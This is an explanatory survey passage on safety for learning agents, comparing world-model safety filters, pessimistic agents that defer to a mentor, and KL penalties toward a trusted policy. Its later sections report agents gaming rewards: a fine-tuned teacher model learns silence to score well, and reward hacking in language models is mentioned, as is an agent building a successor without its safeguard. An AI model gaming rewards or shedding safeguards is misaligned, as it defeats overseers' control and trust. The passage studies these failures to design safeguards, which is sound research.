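In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then tested UNISafe after adding a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across positions and headings, the score was no higher inside the zone than outside it. As in the earlier example of braking on an icy road, the ensemble members made the same wrong prediction.

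Cao and Bansal propose a filter that measures the world model's error at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. The filter uses the sizes of past errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and switches to the backup policy if that value is too low.

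The radius adapts through a running error allowance, which starts at 0.2 in the experiments. An error larger than the radius lowers the allowance by 0.04, which widens later radii, and an error inside it raises the allowance by 0.01. The two changes balance when the error exceeds the radius on about one step in five. A cap, calibrated on held-out trajectories, keeps the search near familiar states. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

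Cao and Bansal then had a simulated robot arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Their filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. They also created mismatches by changing the time step the model assumed or by feeding it delayed images. Under these mismatches, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled without finishing the task because its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the backup policy. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate. They suspect that UNISafe's ensemble members disagreed so often because manipulation is much more complex than steering a car.

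The ensemble disagreed too little in one test and too much in the other, and a different threshold would have made one of the problems worse. Cao and Bansal point out that stalling is the less serious mistake if someone can restart the robot, because breaking a vase can't be undone.

In 480 hardware runs, a robot arm replayed recorded trajectories, some successful and some failed, for throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the researchers jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the world model received images 10 steps old, the best rival filter prevented only half as many failures as the new one. In the example the researchers show, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong.

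The alternative does not solve the problem of irreversible actions, because it can respond only after a prediction error appears. The slipping car spent several steps in the zone before it reached the obstacle. If the first wrong prediction is itself the catastrophe, the method detects the error too late. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

There is a proven bound on how often errors exceed the radius, but it is loose. With the hardware settings and a ten-second run of 150 steps, the bound is 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The proof also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ.

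### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that has a guarantee about unprecedented events. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. A setting β, between 0 and 1, controls its pessimism. The agent adds models in order of weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent considers the first three.

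The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and defers if, under those models, the mentor's value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. It bounds the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time:

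probability ≤ (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the relative weight of an altered copy in which all rewards are zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the two predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the copy's weight relative to the true environment's. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or defers to the mentor.

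The main attraction of the result is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the world-models and has a prior weight above zero.
- The collection also contains the altered copy for every event the designers want to cover. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory.
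- True rewards never fall below some positive amount.
- The mentor never causes the disaster.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But they give no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, because the computation is feasible only for very simple collections of models.

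*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent estimates that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or lower.

With a penalty of L, a probability p of permanent disaster lowers the predicted value to at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover. The optimizing part of the agent is never the first to cause an event if L is at least 2 to the power of the event's description length plus a constant. Each extra bit of description doubles the L needed for this guarantee, so 30 extra bits require an L about a billion times larger.

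Ebtekar and Cohen list several drawbacks of the agent. It is not computable, and it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty. It might also build a successor without the same safeguard, and the mentor might be unable to stop this.

### What a small ensemble leaves out

The theorem's guarantee depends on this vast collection containing a model that fits every observation and still predicts disaster after E. A practical agent replaces the collection with perhaps five neural networks, so it loses that guarantee. Ordinary training only adjusts the networks to fit the records, and records without disasters provide no examples from which to learn to predict one.

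MOReL and UNISafe add the disaster by hand, as a HALT state or a failure label, but apply it only where their networks disagree. Cohen and Hutter's altered copies cover every event in the class, including events that all the other models agree are harmless. In the earlier three-action example, the ensemble agreed on a reward of 3 for action C. With a high enough β, Cohen and Hutter's agent would also consider a world in which C leads to zero reward forever. If nobody had taken C before, the agent would avoid it or ask about it.

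A larger ensemble would help only if training sometimes produced a network that was suitably pessimistic about a given action. If each training run had an independent 1% chance of producing one, an ensemble of 5 would include at least one about 5% of the time, and an ensemble of 300 about 95% of the time.

A real offline agent may also have no mentor to ask for help. HALT exists only in the imagined rollouts, so a deployed agent that finds every action too uncertain still needs something safe to do. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking for help, and that learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. This works only if abstaining is safe, and Lütjens and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway.

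### Staying close to a trusted policy

A KL penalty for departing from recorded behavior may seem to avoid these problems, because it does not rely on disagreement. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it can fail too. Designers usually can't compute the trusted policy itself, so they penalize departures from an imitator, a model that learned to predict what the trusted policy does. Their argument has four steps:

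1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can seek out those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple to describe.
4. An imitator that favors simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

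"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator stays below a bound. The bound depends on the length of the descriptions needed to specify the event, the reward and a target value. It does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the paper shows that this happens extremely slowly.

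A KL penalty may be small even for behavior that the imitator would almost never show. If a policy always does something to which the imitator gives probability p, the KL divergence is log(1/p). A KL limit of 10 therefore allows behavior that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 attempts. At a penalty weight of 0.05, a divergence of 10 would reduce the reward by only 0.5. If a single action is enough to cause a disaster, the agent incurs this penalty only once.

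Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5. Switching to silence early in the conversation used much of the allowed divergence, and staying silent afterward added very little. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher to the fine-tuned one 85% of the time with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20.

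In the experiment, an agent exploited low-probability behavior, but the behavior was harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current models are too weak to test the theory directly. They also acknowledge that their results do not confirm the third step, because the high reward is not what makes silence simple.

One proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted policy gives it. If two models give action X probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and action Y probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the imitator takes X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If the trusted policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is then guaranteed to stay within the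 same budget of the trusted policy.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble a possible step toward it, but are "reluctant to endorse" using one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. None of the ensembles tested in offline reinforcement learning comes with such an argument.

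Some commenters question whether an AI should aim to stay close to a trusted policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one objects that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another argues that people can judge results in more situations than they can judge methods. For example, someone could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken any of the steps toward it. A third doubts that judging results has this advantage, because anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably also extend past behavior to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach could limit superhuman performance.

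Experiments with language models show a similar drawback. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty suppressed reward hacking largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. But that comparison used win rates, which measure average quality, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without the KL penalty when a single response could cause irreversible harm.
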